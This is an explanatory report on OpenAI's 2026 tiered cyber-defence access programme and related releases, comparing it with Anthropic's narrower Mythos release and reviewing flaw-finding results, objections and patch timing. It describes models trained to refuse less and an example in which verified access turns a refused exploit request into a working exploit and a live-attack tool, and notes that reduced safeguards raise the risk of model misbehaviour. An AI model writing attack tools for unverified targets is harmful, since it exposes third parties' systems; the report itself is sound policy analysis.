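In December 2025 OpenAI promised a programme with several levels of access. It also promised a Frontier Risk Council, a group of experienced defenders who would advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse. The programme began two months later and changed several times during 2026.

| Month | What OpenAI offered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber, with fewer blocks on security work | Verified users; more permissive models by invitation |
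| April | More tiers, and GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers for the new model |
| May | A preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | The full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified defenders whose work required it |
| August | Two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber in Red | Approved individuals and organisations |
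| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A select group of Red customers, with the others to follow within weeks |

According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. Daybreak is OpenAI's wider cyber-defence initiative. Blue offers general models with fewer blocks on defensive work, and Red offers models trained specifically for security.

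The meaning of "strongest" has also changed. In May, OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, because it had trained the new model mainly to refuse less. The later cyber models refused less and also had extra training in security skills.

OpenAI did not mention the Frontier Risk Council in the posts that launched and expanded the programme between February and August, so readers cannot tell from them whether the council helped decide what each tier could do.

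### One request at three levels

In May, OpenAI published an example of how the levels differed. The makers of React, a popular set of tools for building websites, have disclosed a flaw, and a user asks for a working exploit for it.

An ordinary user who asks for an exploit gets either a warning and an invitation to apply for trusted access, or an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a verified user, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

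The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. With ordinary trusted access, the model declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the live attack, although in OpenAI's example it tests the tool only on a practice server. The server was named "fouad-rsc-poc", so Matin probably prepared the demonstration.

The second request included a web address but no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. OpenAI relied on its earlier checks of the account, its monitoring and its limits on approved uses.

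By August the gap between access tiers was very wide for advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of these requests with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% with Red access. Blue access hardly changed how Sol handled them, but it is meant for more routine work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, which the test did not measure.

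### Does the November release fit Matin's principle?

When Matin spoke of "every single team", he can't have meant that every team should immediately get the most permissive model, because OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber that same day. In his May post on X, he recommended that developers use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access instead of GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber also went first to what Shao called a "small handful" of customers.

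The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may be the better choice for some work. In August OpenAI found that it beat the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI thought GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

However, ordinary teams also need some of the capabilities OpenAI reserves for Red access, because writing exploits helps them decide which flaws to fix first. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of one set of exploit tasks based on widely used business software, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

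The release fits Matin's principle if it is a short first stage and any competent team can qualify for Red. If most teams can't qualify, OpenAI will be deciding which defenders can test their own systems the way an attacker would.

### Anthropic's narrower release

A week before Matin's briefing, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a chosen group of technology and security companies, about 40 according to Axios. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely.

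The best argument for that choice is that a few companies make much of the software everyone else uses, so their repairs protect millions of people who have never heard of Mythos. Forty organisations are also easier to vet and monitor than thousands. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Axios that the approach resembled responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so the software's maker can fix it before the public hears about it.

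The best argument for OpenAI's wider access is that large companies will never inspect a hospital's booking system or a small firm's server settings. Brockman asked the public GPT-5.6 Sol to check a simple personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including settings that let outsiders forge emails from Brockman, and fixed the problems within about an hour. Many of them were probably not exploitable on their own, but nobody in a programme for 40 large organisations would have looked for them.

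Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, gave another reason for broad access in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. Baker said attackers can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems", so defence is still needed even if they can't get the best model.

The companies differed less than they seemed to. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people to Trusted Access, but it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a much more limited group. Shao reported that, by November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all offering vetted users capabilities that their public models might block. Wide access makes most sense for finding and fixing ordinary flaws, while Anthropic's caution makes more sense for writing exploits. Stanislav Fort, who runs the security firm Aisle, also drew this distinction in April.

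### Flaws found and flaws fixed

OpenAI's main defensive product began as Aardvark, an agent that reads code, tries to trigger suspected flaws in a sandbox and drafts repairs for people to review. It found 92% of the known or planted flaws in a set of test projects, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. That figure does not measure how many false alarms Aardvark raised.

OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI reported that the product had scanned 1.2 million code changes in the previous 30 days and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI also said it had cut the rate of false alarms by more than half during testing. By mid-April, the product had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws.

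The table compares what later projects found with what people or software fixed. Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source projects.

| Work in 2026 | Flaws found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Security, March to June | No total given | People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed; software judged over 500,000 fixed |
| Patch the Planet, early results in June | Hundreds | Dozens of patches merged |
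| Firefox, with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 new high-severity flaws | Mozilla began adding fixes soon after the reports |
| Linux, with GPT-6 Cyber | 948 with working exploits | The system drafted patches for all 948 |

The Codex Security totals come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The larger total is hard to interpret because software made the judgement and OpenAI did not break the fixes down by severity.

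The Firefox result is stronger because Mozilla rated the 81 flaws itself. InternetUA reported that OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and suggested fixes, and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. Bot Mutiny cites a Crypto Briefing report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security notice for Firefox 159.

An earlier Firefox flaw shows why speed matters. GPT-5.5 found it during safety testing, and Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the fix caused five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. If so, several teams had probably found the flaw independently, and criminals could have too.

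OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the Linux project cost $1.2 million in computing at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws, including a draft patch. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. InternetUA reported that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's developers. Draft patches don't protect users until the developers accept them and users install the update.

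### Objections and replies

An identity check can't prove good intentions, since a verified employee may turn to crime or a thief may take over an honest person's account. National cyber agencies raise a harder problem, because some governments attack other countries' networks as well as defend their own. OpenAI's partners include several governments and NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

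OpenAI replies that, besides checking identity, it monitors use, restricts what users may do and can limit access for customers who don't let it keep records of their activity. These measures should deter people who have something to lose and help OpenAI stop repeated abuse. They are weaker against a patient spy or someone who needs to misuse the model only once. They also can't make the model trustworthy, and OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards increases the risk of misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by its users.

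The volunteers who maintain open-source software may also receive reports faster than they can handle them. Maintainers told OpenAI that they were already getting too many low-quality reports. OpenAI cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the year's new code in 94% of the widely used projects studied.

To address this, Trail of Bits engineers in Patch the Planet check every security issue before a maintainer sees it, remove duplicates and help write the fix. This works well for the projects it reaches, but OpenAI said Trail of Bits had committed its entire security research organisation to the first effort, which covered 19 projects. Expert review on that scale can't reach most open-source software, so volunteers' time may remain the limit however good the models become.

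Cost favours large companies, and Axios noted in April that not everyone would pay to run such models. In February, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for using its models, and in April it said its free security scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The subsidy largely solves the price problem for those who receive it, but a small water company still needs someone with the time and knowledge to act on the results.

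Some critics doubt that special access adds much, because public models already find many bugs. Axios reported that researchers at Aisle found widely available models could detect some of the flaws Mythos had uncovered. The critics are largely right about routine searches, and a team shouldn't wait for approval before starting those. But public models are much less useful for proving that a flaw is dangerous, partly because they refuse such requests. The critics' point also supports OpenAI's broader argument, because if public models can find these flaws, attackers can use those models too, and defenders have less time.

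OpenAI also profits from alarm about AI's cyber capabilities. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth security model of 2026, and Shao described the security market as an important way to win more business customers. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion.

In OpenAI's defence, Brockman told readers to consider competitors' tools as well, and Anthropic and Google signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. But those companies sell similar products, as do many of the security firms that signed, so their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is urgent. The repairs to Firefox are better evidence that the tools work, because Mozilla had its own reasons to check the reports.

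### How long defenders have

Even a published fix can help attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reported that Mozilla had seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could do this with a Firefox patch. Defenders therefore need time to install fixes as well as write them, and AI may shorten how long they can safely wait between the two.

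In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack tools become widely available. If Brockman is right about open-weight models, defenders may have only a few months after each major advance.
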